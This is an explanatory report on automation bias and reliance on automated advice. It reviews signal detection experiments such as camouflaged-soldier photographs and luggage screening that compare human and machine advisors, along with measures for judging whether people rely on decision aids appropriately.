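# Automation bias: why people favour automated advice in tasks with a demonstrably right answer, and what the evidence shows

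## What automation bias is and what makes an answer demonstrable

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on the output of an automated system. Much of the early research concerned pilots and other people who monitor machinery, and the term has since spread to medicine, military work and AI policy. Psychologists who study how people take advice use the term slightly differently, to mean a greater readiness to follow advice from a machine than the same advice from a person.

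Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) used a visual detection task in three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, partly to compare reliance on automated aids with reliance on people. In a typical trial, a student saw a photograph of open terrain for less than a second. The photograph might or might not show a camouflaged soldier. The word "present" then appeared on the screen. Some students believed that a computer had produced it, and others that it was another person's answer. Each student then had to answer "present" or "absent", and only the experimenter, who had chosen the photograph, knew which was right. In this research, an aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Its reliability is the share of cases in which the recommendation is correct.

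Suppose the student saw only grass but answered "present" because that word was on the screen. Whether that counts as bias depends on how good the aid is, what the student could have done instead, and whether the same word from a person would have had the same effect.

### Two meanings of one term

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation with NASA, used "automation bias" to mean the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. For example, a pilot could work out what is happening from the instruments but acts on the computer's assessment instead. This over-reliance sense of the term is also current in AI policy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and they worry about people who favour its output even when other information contradicts it.

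In research on advice, automation bias means that people give more weight to advice from a machine than to equally good advice from a person. The literature often combines this meaning with a second one. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation on human and automated advice, uses the term for people's tendencies to trust automated advisors more than human ones and to become complacent and reliant on automated advice.

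Over-relying on automated advice is different from preferring it to human advice, and people can do either without the other. People who always follow a mediocre computer and an equally mediocre colleague, without checking the evidence, over-rely on the computer but don't prefer it. If people should move halfway towards a piece of advice, but move 40 per cent of the way when it comes from a computer and 30 per cent when it comes from a person, they prefer the computer and still use it too little. An experiment therefore needs a human advisor for comparison if it is to reveal a preference. Changing only the label on the advice provides that comparison, but it can't establish that anyone relied on the advice too much.

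### Misuse, disuse, and errors of omission and commission

Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would give better results. For example, a student who alone judges 80 per cent of the photographs correctly drops to 60 per cent by always adopting the answers of an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time. Disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would give better results, as when a student who is right 60 per cent of the time never changes an answer to match an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues take both terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who introduced them in 1997.

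An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong recommendation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight task. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while also pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. By design, the aid gave no prompt on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for students who had worked without any aid from the start. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

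The same students did better overall than those without the aid, giving about 89 correct responses in 100 compared with 84. Relying on the aid led them to make errors on particular events but improved their results across the whole session, so a count of omission and commission errors is not enough to show that a person should have relied on the aid less.

People can also make such errors without much faith in the machine. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students later estimated the aid's accuracy at around 81 or 82 per cent, below the true figure of 94, yet they had still made errors by following it. Many studies use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but Prahl points out that theorists mostly define trust as a willingness to take a risk on somebody, while experimenters mostly measure what people do with advice.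 In this report, "reliance" means that behaviour.

Both kinds of error also occur outside laboratory studies of students. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that imperfect decision aids lead both experts and novices to make these errors, and they give attention a central role in explaining why.

### When can people show that an answer is correct?

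The idea of demonstrability comes from research on groups, and at first it had nothing to do with machines. In 1980 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin divided the problems that groups tackle into intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, which turn on taste, values or an unknowable future and have none. An algebra problem is intellective. Choosing the best painting in a show is judgmental, because the jury has to settle what "best" means before it can award anything. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out what it takes for an answer to be demonstrable. As Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise them, there are four conditions:

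1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
2. The available information is enough to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and the motivation to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when someone presents it.

Someone who can multiply and add, but could never have solved the equation 3x + 4 = 19, can still confirm that x is 5 by working out that three fives plus four make 19. This example meets all four conditions for demonstrability. Few tasks that groups face are as clear-cut, which is why Levine and Smith prefer to treat demonstrability as a continuum. Algebra and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi lie near the top, while mock jury decisions and questions of attitude lie near the bottom.

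The continuum predicts how groups behave. As answers become less demonstrable, people look less at the answer and more at who supports it. When a solution is obvious once somebody states it, a single member with the right answer usually persuades the group, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, the correct member needs the support of one other person, because the rest cannot fully see for themselves that the answer is right. On questions of judgment, the larger faction tends to prevail.

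Demonstrability therefore depends partly on the people involved. The equation is not demonstrable to someone who has never learned algebra, or to a group whose only mathematician is unwilling to explain it. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022) reports work by Nate Meikle, who treats demonstrability as something group members can raise by showing that their own proposals are correct and recognising when other people's are. Beliefs about the task also matter. Levine and Smith describe a finding that groups dwell less on information everybody already shares when an experimenter presents their task as having a demonstrably correct answer.

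### Having a right answer and being able to check it

A defendant either committed the crime or did not. Levine and Smith remark that a jury's verdict may be correct in some absolute sense, but nothing available in the jury room allows one juror to prove it to another.

The same gap exists in advice experiments, where it is easy to overlook because the experimenter has the answer key. The task looks intellective to the experimenter, who can score every response as right or wrong, but participants may have only a half-formed impression and someone else's advice, with no way to check the answer at the time.

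The terrain photograph task meets Laughlin and Ellis's requirement of a shared system, because everyone agrees on what it means for a soldier to be in the picture. It falls short on their other conditions. A glimpse of under a second often doesn't give the student enough information to settle the question, the aid gives a one-word answer without demonstrating it, and the student cannot recognise that answer as correct because the photograph has gone. Most of the shortfall comes from the procedure rather than the subject matter. If the picture stayed on the screen and a colleague pointed to the soldier's helmet, "present" would be about as demonstrable as an answer can be. "Absent" would still be harder to demonstrate, since the only proof is a search of the whole picture. An airport screener who suspects a weapon in an X-ray image is better placed than the student, because the screener can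 usually have the bag opened.

Tasks of this sort are signal detection tasks: a person decides whether a target is present in noisy evidence. Researchers score them in a way that takes the noise for granted. They count hits, the share of targets a person reports, and false alarms, the share of empty pictures in which the person reports a target all the same. From these they calculate sensitivity, written d′:

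d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Somebody with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. If that person becomes readier to answer "present", the figures might move to 93 and 31 per cent, which again gives a d′ of about 2, because the person's ability to tell a soldier from a bush has not changed. The need for such a measure is a sign of how far these tasks are from algebra, where nobody has to separate what solvers can discern from what they are inclined to guess.

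Number sequences come closer to having a demonstrable answer but fall short in a different way. A participant sees 2, 4, 8 and has to supply the next number, and an advisor suggests 16. The sequence is still on the screen, so the participant can look for a rule that yields 16 and find that doubling does. But adding 2, then 4, then 6 fits the three numbers just as well and gives 14. Strictly speaking, the numbers determine an answer only when combined with a shared expectation about which rules are natural. Levine and Smith make the same point about a card game in which groups try to discover a hidden rule. Groups can demonstrate whether a proposed rule fits the cards played so far, but not which of several fitting rules to try next, and on that choice they often go with the majority. If the advice on a sequence is only a number, the participant also has to reconstruct the reasoning behind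 it. Participants who find the rule can confirm the advice, but the others are in roughly the same position as the student with the vanished photograph.

Sorting tasks by whether a right answer exists, and separately by whether the person can check advice about it, gives two quite different orders.

| Task | Does a right answer exist at the time? | Can the person check the advice at the time? |
|---|---|---|
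| Algebra problem, with pencil and time | Yes | Yes |
| Gauge warning, with accurate gauges in view | Yes | Yes |
| Next number in a sequence, rule not given | Yes, by convention | Partly |
| Soldier in a photograph that has disappeared | Yes | No |
| Jury verdict | Yes, in principle | Rarely |
| Next month's demand for surgical gloves | Not yet | No |
| Best painting in a show | No | No |

By the middle column the vanished photograph belongs with algebra. By the right-hand column it belongs with the sales forecast.

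How we judge someone for following bad advice depends partly on whether they could have checked it. Skitka's students could check every recommendation against a gauge, so those who followed a wrong one had relied on the aid instead of checking. That is automation bias in the sense of over-reliance, and it is fair to call it a lapse. A student with only a faint memory of a photograph has no such check. Deferring to a reliable aid may then be the best policy, even though it will occasionally produce a commission error.

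### The claim that the preference belongs to demonstrable tasks

The claim at issue comes from Prahl's summary of earlier research, which comes before the paper's tests of new hypotheses. Prahl writes that many studies have found that people use automated advice more, and that this has been linked to people expecting it to perform better and be more reliable. Prahl describes the effect as robust, but adds that it seems to hold only for highly demonstrable tasks, and gives signal detection and working out a numerical sequence as examples.

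The claim that people favour automated advice on tasks with a demonstrably right answer because they expect machines to be accurate has three parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that the preference is robust requires repeated comparisons that change only the supposed source of the advice. Showing that expectation causes the preference requires studies that measure what people expect of each advisor or, better, alter it. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines hardly ever err. It raises trust at first but makes a visible error more damaging to that trust. The restriction to demonstrable tasks is the hardest part to establish. It requires studies that vary demonstrability while holding the advisors, the advice and the difficulty constant. A difference in results between studies that used photographs and studies that used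 forecasts isn't enough, because photographs and forecasts differ in many other ways.

The evidence in Prahl's literature survey is more mixed than that one passage suggests. The survey lists a handful of studies in which people mistrusted automation from the outset, and others that found no difference between human and automated advice. It also describes a long record of what researchers now call algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, or rejecting it when it is correct. For instance, clinical psychologists in the middle of the twentieth century resisted statistical methods of diagnosis that were considerably more accurate than their own judgment. To explain the conflict, Prahl suggests at one point that people prefer automation for diagnostic tasks, where the signal is already either present or absent, and human judgment for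 predictive ones. This distinction overlaps with the claim about demonstrability but is not the same, since finding the next number in a sequence sounds like prediction even though the answer is already fixed.

If a task is demonstrable in Laughlin and Ellis's sense, the person receiving advice can see whether it is correct, so the source should hardly matter to anyone who checks. This makes it puzzling to claim that people favour automated advice in such tasks. Prahl classes number sequences and the search for military equipment in aerial photographs as highly demonstrable, and the claim makes more sense if "demonstrable" there means only that a right answer exists. People may then rely on a machine because they think machines are good at finding right answers and they cannot verify this one themselves. That explanation is plausible, but it applies to tasks where people cannot check the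 answer, and it predicts that the preference should shrink once they can.

### How experimenters measure the weight people give to advice

Most advice research on numerical questions uses a procedure called the judge-advisor system. The participant, called the judge, makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and may then revise their own. Only the judge's final estimate counts. To compare machines with people, the experimenter gives different groups the same kind of advice but labels it as coming from an algorithm for one group and from a person, such as an experienced surgeon, for another.

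Participants must be free to ignore the advice and have something to lose by taking it, because both conditions affect what the results mean. Experimenters often pay for accuracy to create that possible loss. They also need to control the quality of the advice. In Prahl's forecasting experiments, the software calculated each piece of advice to be a fixed percentage better or worse than the participant's own first forecast, so that a lucky first guess could not make the advisor seem inaccurate.

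The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first answers 40, receives the advice 60 and revises to 50, they have moved 10 of a possible 20, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they stayed at 40 and 1 if they adopted 60. If participants give equally good advice more weight on average when it is labelled as coming from a computer rather than a human, they have shown automation bias in the preference sense.

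The fraction is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a participant who goes from 40 to 43 on hearing 41 scores 3. People sometimes overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives scores above 1 or below 0. Prahl follows common practice and cuts these scores off at 1 and 0. They made up less than 5 per cent of the data, so this changes the averages little, but it erases any difference between someone who ignored an algorithm and someone who moved away from its advice. Averages can also hide differences within a group, since the mean is 0.5 both when everyone goes halfway and when half the group adopts the advice fully and the other half ignores it.

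More important, the weight of advice does not measure whether the advice brought the estimate closer to the truth. When the participant in the earlier example moves from 40 to 50, the weight is 0.5 whether the correct figure is 58 or 42, but the error falls from 18 to 8 in the first case and rises from 2 to 8 in the second. A difference in weight between two labels can reveal a preference, but calling the reliance misuse or disuse also requires knowing how accurate the advice and the first estimates were.

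None of this carries over directly to the terrain photograph, because no answer lies between "present" and "absent". With yes-or-no answers, experimenters count how often people give up their own answer for the aid's, or how often they repeat the aid's mistakes. Even these counts are ambiguous when the advice comes before the participant has answered. A student who spotted the soldier and a student who saw only grass but followed the aid both answer "present". To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to compare the students with people who looked at the same photographs without an aid.

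## Human and automated advice in signal detection tasks

In the experiments with camouflaged-soldier photographs, students seemed to rely too much on the aid when they saw its answer before giving their own, but most refused to rely on it when they saw its answer afterwards, even after learning that it was far more accurate than they were. These results do not show whether people prefer advice from machines to advice from other people. The direct evidence on that question comes from the soldier experiments that included a human advisor and from studies of luggage screening and similar searches.

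### The soldier task and its scoring

In the procedure that Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a student viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged, and the rest contained only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second.

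The researchers told students that the aid, a "contrast detector", was a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If the scan indicated that a soldier was probably there, the screen showed "present" with a red circle; otherwise it showed "absent" with a green one. Students then gave their own answer on the next screen. They could take as long as they liked, but they could no longer see the photograph. They knew that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious mistakes. Finally, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

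The researchers did not simply count wrong answers. Answers and confidence ratings together rank the slides from "surely a soldier" to "surely empty". If we draw one slide with a soldier and one without at random, there is some chance that the student has ranked them the right way round. That chance equals the area under what signal detection theorists call the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the researchers defined the error rate as what remains:

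error rate = 1 − area under the curve

A perfect observer has an error rate of 0, and someone who guesses has an error rate of .5. The researchers used the error rate on slides where the aid was wrong as their measure of misuse, and the rate on slides where it was right as their measure of disuse.

### Advice before the answer

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet et al. (2001) used this procedure with 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without an aid, and the others had one that was right about 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Students with an aid had an error rate of .27 when it was wrong and .13 when it was right. The difference was statistically significant at all three levels of reliability, so Dzindolet et al. concluded that misuse was more prevalent than disuse.

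This conclusion is weaker than it looks. A student who ignored the aid would have about equal error rates where it was right and where it was wrong, as long as its mistakes did not fall on unusually hard photographs. A student who always copied the aid would have an error rate of 1 where it was wrong and 0 where it was right. Any reliance on the aid, even reliance that improves the student's accuracy, therefore produces a gap in the direction the researchers found. The observed rates of .27 and .13 are also much closer to what ignoring the aid would produce than to what copying it would.

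A rough count of errors supports the same conclusion. If we treat the two figures as ordinary error rates and assume that they apply at every level of reliability, a student who judges 200 slides with the 90 per cent aid will make, on average, 5.4 errors on the 20 slides where the aid is wrong and 23.4 on the 180 where it is right. That is nearly 29 errors, whereas copying the aid would produce only 20. Students with the best aid would therefore have gained by relying on it more.

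For the 60 per cent aid, however, the same arithmetic gives about 37 errors, against 80 for a student who copied the aid. Its advice helped unless the student would have made fewer than 37 errors alone, in which case it did harm. The case that people misused the advice is therefore strongest for the least accurate aid, and even there it depends on how well people do without help.

The students relied on a mediocre aid about as much as on a good one, which is harder to explain. Dzindolet and colleagues note that students received the information about the aid's reliability early in the experiment, and suggest that feedback after every slide might have made them pay more attention to it.

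Later detection studies give some support to the idea that people adjust too little. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared unaided detection with detection assisted by aids of 60, 85 and 96 per cent reliability. The two better aids improved performance and the 60 per cent aid did not. This doesn't contradict the soldier study, because people who give every aid the same weight will still gain more from a good one. But Bartlett and McCarley describe what their participants did as disuse, although the advice was available to help them decide. They compare performance with the best that the person and the aid could reach together, and *Leaving money on the table* (2025) likewise attributes the usual shortfall from that level to disuse. The soldier results therefore don't prove that early advice makes people over-rely on it.

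This version of the task also had no human advisor, but in a footnote to the framework report, Dzindolet and colleagues write that they would expect people to use a human aid's decisions as a shortcut too. On that view, students take the shortcut because an answer is available before they have worked one out, whether it came from a person or a machine. This makes automation bias, in the sense of over-reliance, a special case of a general habit, and gives no reason to expect people to prefer machines.

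### Advice after the answer

In the other version of the task, students viewed a slide, answered, rated their confidence and then saw the contrast detector's decision. Because this came too late to affect their answers, the researchers measured reliance with a single choice at the end. Students would earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides, and each had to choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count. Before choosing, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made over the whole run.

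Of those who had just learned that the aid was far superior, 81 per cent still staked the reward on their own decisions. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, also described in the framework report, 67 per cent of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. This is disuse, because the students knew the aid's answers were better and would have earned more by choosing them.

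However, they would not have earned much more. A student who made 40 errors in 200 slides, working with an aid that made 20, can expect eight correct answers on ten random slides, compared with nine for the aid. Self-reliance costs this student 50 cents on average. Someone might willingly give that up to have the outcome depend on their own work, even if they did not believe they had outperformed the computer.

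The students' written reasons suggest that some of them thought this way. In one experiment, nearly a quarter justified their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves, as we would expect if the choice measured trust. But others cited a moral obligation to rely on themselves, and one wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed "more 'fair'". In a condition where the aid and the student had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent remarked that relying on the aid would not earn them more. They were right, but equal earnings would be a reason for indifference, not for choosing themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that self-reliance gave them an illusion of control.

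The same researchers found that students disused the aid less when they received feedback on its superior performance after each slide, at the end of the run, or both. Feedback can therefore reduce people's refusal to rely on a good aid, although a total of errors alone often does not.

In the framework report, the researchers argue that people cannot use late advice as a shortcut, so over-reliance disappears. They rightly call this evidence indirect. The two versions of the task differ in more than timing, so comparing them cannot show that timing alone turns misuse into disuse. The advice-first version counts errors slide by slide, and students can give the aid some weight without leaving the decision to it. In the advice-last version, students make one choice between two complete sets of answers, with money at stake and sometimes after a comparison of scores. A student who sensibly combined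 the aid's verdicts with their own impressions in the first version could refuse to rely entirely on the aid in the second without having changed their opinion of it. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to vary when the advice appears and keep the same measure of reliance.

Even so, the timing of the aid's verdict could plausibly matter. Once people have committed to an answer, they have something to defend, and the verdict can only confirm or contradict it. A verdict that comes earlier can shape what they think they saw. If the screen shows the word "present", they can easily reinterpret a brief glimpse of grass and shadow as the target.

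### Soldiers, with a person in the machine's place

The 2002 soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues included human advisors. Students were generally biased towards relying on themselves. They reported favouring the automated aid over the human one, but in practice were more likely to disuse the automated aid than the human aid.

The students appeared to prefer machines in their questionnaire answers but people in their behaviour. Their expectations do not settle which they preferred. In an earlier study by the same group, students predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 trials and that a previous participant would make about 46, but such high expectations may be exactly what makes people rely less on a machine once it errs. Dzindolet and colleagues use this explanation, the perfect automation schema, to account for the difference between what students said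 and what they did.

The students' written justifications make the behavioural result more surprising. In one of the reward experiments described in the framework report, about 44 per cent of students with a human aid cited a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 17 per cent of those with an automated aid. Students apparently felt worse about profiting from another student's work than from a computer's. If that scruple were the main influence on their choice, they should have disused the human aid more than the automated one.

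This counts against the claim that people use automated advice more in detection tasks. The soldier-photograph task is about as typical a detection task as the literature contains, and the students used the machine less even though they expected more of it.

### Luggage screening with "novice" and "expert" advisors

A study comparing human and automated advice also has to specify what sort of person and what sort of machine gives it. A student's advice differs from a specialist's, and people may wonder whether a program is a crude prototype or a tested product. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, varied these qualities in an airline luggage-screening task. Participants received advice from a human or automated advisor, which the researcher described as a novice or an expert, and whose accuracy was high or low.

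When the advisers were described as novices, participants depended more on the machine than on the person. When they were described as experts, participants' use of the machine's advice dropped significantly relative to their use of the human's once the supposedly expert machine made errors. Yet their stated trust was always higher in the machine. As with the soldiers, measuring only trust would have shown a consistent preference for automation that was not present in participants' behaviour.

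Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, describes in more detail what appears to be the experiment that Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2007. Participants searched 200 simulated bags for contraband with an advisor that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. When the machine was 70 per cent reliable, participants at first followed the "expert" version more than the "novice" version, but by the end they followed the novice version more. They also came to think the expert machine was less reliable, although the two were equally accurate. At 90 per cent reliability, they thought the expert machine was more reliable.

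The description therefore accounted for much of the result. A "novice" machine still seems to benefit from what people assume about computers in general, while a "novice" person is just someone who isn't very good at the job. If so, the novice comparison favours the machine for reasons that have little to do with the advice. The expert comparison is fairer, and there the machine did worse once it had made mistakes.

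Descriptions of an advisor affect people's judgments even when no human advisor is involved. In Spain's own experiment, 115 participants looked for hidden targets in radar images in a simulated military task, with advice from a diagnostic system described as expert or novice. They were more likely to report targets that weren't there when the system was described as expert. The system's description and its displayed confidence mattered most when the images were poor, perhaps because people rely on what they know about an advisor when they can see little for themselves. Because both advisors were machines, the result can't show whether a human expert would have had the same influence.

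### When the human advisor loses more ground

A small brain-imaging experiment points the other way. Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016), in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, asked 24 people to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Twelve were told that their advice came from a human expert, and twelve that it came from a machine. On each trial, participants were advised to search or clear the bag before they saw the image, so that they would not anchor on an answer of their own. They then saw the image for four seconds, accepted or rejected the advice and learned whether they had been correct. They began with $40 and lost 30 cents for each wrong answer.

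The advice was correct 60 per cent of the time, and all its errors were false alarms. Half the bags contained a knife, and the advisor recommended searching all of these, along with four in five of the harmless bags. Advice to clear a bag was therefore always right, but it was given for only one bag in ten. Advice to search was given for the other nine and was right about 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

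Averaged over the whole task, participants accepted advice from the human and the machine about equally often. But their acceptance of bad advice changed significantly differently over time, and by the second half, the group with the human advisor accepted less of it than the group with the machine. The evidence for that second-half difference is weaker than the reported p-value of .040 suggests. That figure is one-tailed, and the two-tailed test that Goodyear and colleagues name as their standard gives about .08. With only twelve people in each group, this is only weak evidence that the machine kept more of its influence.

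Before the task began, participants in Goodyear's experiment rated the human advisor as more reliable than the machine, the opposite of what Dzindolet's students expected. Ratings of the human then fell, while those of the machine did not. The researchers had predicted that ratings of the machine would fall more, as in Madhavan's experiment. They suggest that the type of error may explain the difference, since their advisors gave only false alarms and Madhavan's also missed targets. Another possibility is that ratings have further to fall for whichever advisor people rate more highly at the start, in this case the human.

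Both advised groups also performed worse than ten people who had done the task without advice. This is limited evidence of misuse, because the unaided participants were in a separate behavioural study and the advised ones worked inside a scanner. The advice may therefore not explain all of the difference.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, reports a similar asymmetry. Participants watched simulated footage from unmanned vehicles searching an office building, which could show critical signals such as a terrorist or an unconscious civilian. They worked with two teammates at a time, either two people, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its recommendation if they believed it was human than if they believed it was a robot. The type of teammates also affected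 how much one teammate's reliability influenced participants' view of the other.

Not every study finds that the source of advice matters. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants estimated the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans with help from different kinds of support agent, including technical systems. The task borders on numerical estimation, because participants judged how much malignant tissue was present rather than whether there was any. A failure reduced agreement with the agent's recommendations about equally for every kind of agent. Participants also estimated the support's reliability at 77 per cent on average, although it had been right in 90 or 100 per cent of cases. Image analysis is an obvious job for a computer, so if people assume that machines hardly ever err, that assumption ought to have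 shown up here.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Most of these experiments give one group of people a human advisor and another group a machine. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, instead gave each participant both, to find out what people do when the two conflict. Participants did an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person.

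When one advisor answers "present" and the other "absent", the participant's answer will always agree with one of them, even if the participant ignored both. Agreement alone therefore can't show that the participant relied on that advisor. Merritt and colleagues report high disuse of both advisors, which fits the self-reliance seen in the soldier experiments.

Among the participants who used advice, those who liked the machine more than the person shifted their reliance towards the machine during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they used. This suggests that attitudes to machines affect which advisor people turn to early on, but it isn't evidence that people as a group preferred the machine. In tasks other than detection, people may even trust the human more at first. In *Who's the real expert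 here?*, where participants chose a route for a military convoy, they tended to trust the human advisor more unless the automated one was described as having far greater expertise.

The direct comparisons yield the following results for behaviour, leaving aside what participants said about trust.

| Study | Task | Whose advice did people use more? |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002 | Soldier in terrain | The person's; they disused the machine more |
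| Madhavan, "novice" advisors | Luggage screening | The machine's |
| Madhavan, "expert" advisors | Luggage screening | The machine lost ground to the person after errors |
| Goodyear and colleagues | Luggage screening | No overall difference; some sign that bad advice from the machine kept more influence |
| Ross | Search of a building | The robot's, after an obvious error |
| Merritt and colleagues | X-ray screening with both advisors at once | High disuse of both |

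Only Madhavan's comparison between "novices" shows a clear advantage for the machine. In Ross's study, the advantage appears after a conspicuous mistake, and in Goodyear's it is a statistically fragile difference in how people treated bad advice late in the task. In the soldier experiments, which had by far the largest known sample of these studies, people used the human's advice more but told the researchers that they favoured the machine.

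## How much reliance would be right, and how people fall short of it

To judge whether people rely too much on an advisor, we have to compare them with an ideal user given the same advice. Comparing how much they use two different advisors is not enough. Even an ideal user will often follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

### When it is right to follow wrong advice

Suppose a person judging photographs is right 70 per cent of the time, an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 photographs, we can expect both to be right on 63 (.7 × .9 × 100), only the aid on 27, only the person on 7, and neither on 3. They disagree on 34 photographs, and the aid is right on 27 of those, or 79 per cent. If the person can use only the two yes-or-no answers, the best policy is to take the aid's answer every time. The person will then be right on 90 photographs and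 wrong on the ten where the aid is wrong.

These counts assume that the person's and the aid's errors are independent, but the best policy is the same however the errors overlap. The aid is 20 percentage points more accurate, so the photographs that only the aid gets right outnumber those that only the person gets right by 20 in 100.

Our ideal user would score 1 for misuse, the maximum, and 0 for disuse on the measures that Dzindolet et al. used in the soldier task. Yet any other policy would make this person less accurate.

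If the aid is instead right 60 per cent of the time, only the person is right on 28 photographs and only the aid is right on 18. The person is therefore right in 61 per cent of their disagreements and should always keep their own answer. But the two will still make the same mistake on 12 photographs. If a researcher counts agreement with wrong advice as misuse and disagreement with correct advice as disuse, this person will score 30 per cent on both (12 of the aid's 40 errors and 18 of its 60 correct answers), even though they could have done the whole task with the aid switched off.

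### Judging reliance by its outcome

Researchers still score reliance in this way. A 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, calculates misuse as the share of the aid's wrong cues that participants accepted, and treats 0 per cent as calibrated use. Participants could reach zero only by recognising every false alarm, or by rejecting good cues along with the false ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, 13 of which reported over-reliance as agreement with incorrect advice.

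About ten of the 22 used a newer pair of measures, which count only cases where a person's first answer could reveal the influence of the advice. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after receiving right advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of initially right answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice. These measures exclude the accidental agreement in the example with the 60 per cent aid. However, the ideal user of the 90 per cent aid would score 100 per cent on AI reliance and 0 per cent on self-reliance. A researcher who wants high scores on both would therefore still find fault with the best available policy.

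*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names two standards for judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice proved right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was the better bet at the time. Only the strategy-graded standard can show whether someone relied too much, because people decide before they know the outcome.

Grading by outcome can also lead researchers to contradict themselves, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People who do better with an AI system than they would alone, but worse than the system would alone, seem to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort those people's errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which they classify as relying too much.

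Guo and colleagues propose measuring how often people take the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and comparing that with how often an ideal user would. They divide the lost accuracy or pay into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it on the wrong cases, which can happen even when people follow it the right number of times.

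This method can detect real over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants took the AI's answer more often than an ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. The main analysis compares them with an ideal user who has, in effect, seen how every question turned out, which exaggerates what a real person could have achieved. A more conservative calculation supported the same conclusions.

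A modest ability to tell good advice from bad may not make selective use worthwhile. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), which dates from the era of expert systems but was posted online later, gives the example of a user who is right 60 per cent of the time alone and an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time. The user considers each piece of advice, accepts half of it without being able to tell which half is better, and solves the remaining problems in a hurry, with 40 per cent accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 55 per cent, worse than either the user or the aid alone. If the user accepts 70 per cent of the right advice and only 30 per cent of the wrong advice, overall accuracy rises to 66 per cent, which is still below the 70 per cent that would come from accepting everything.

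The answer changes when the user is better at telling right advice from wrong. In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55 per cent of the time, but the user accepts 90 per cent of its right advice and only 10 per cent of its wrong advice. Together they are right 68 per cent of the time, more often than either would be alone.

### What a person can add to a better aid

People usually have more to go on than a bare yes or no. A soldier standing in the open leaves a stronger impression than a patch of odd shadow, so a person can overrule the aid when their own impression is strong and defer to it when the impression is faint. Signal detection theory puts a ceiling on what they can gain by doing this. If the person and the aid each produce a graded judgement of the evidence, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two judgements has a sensitivity of

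d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

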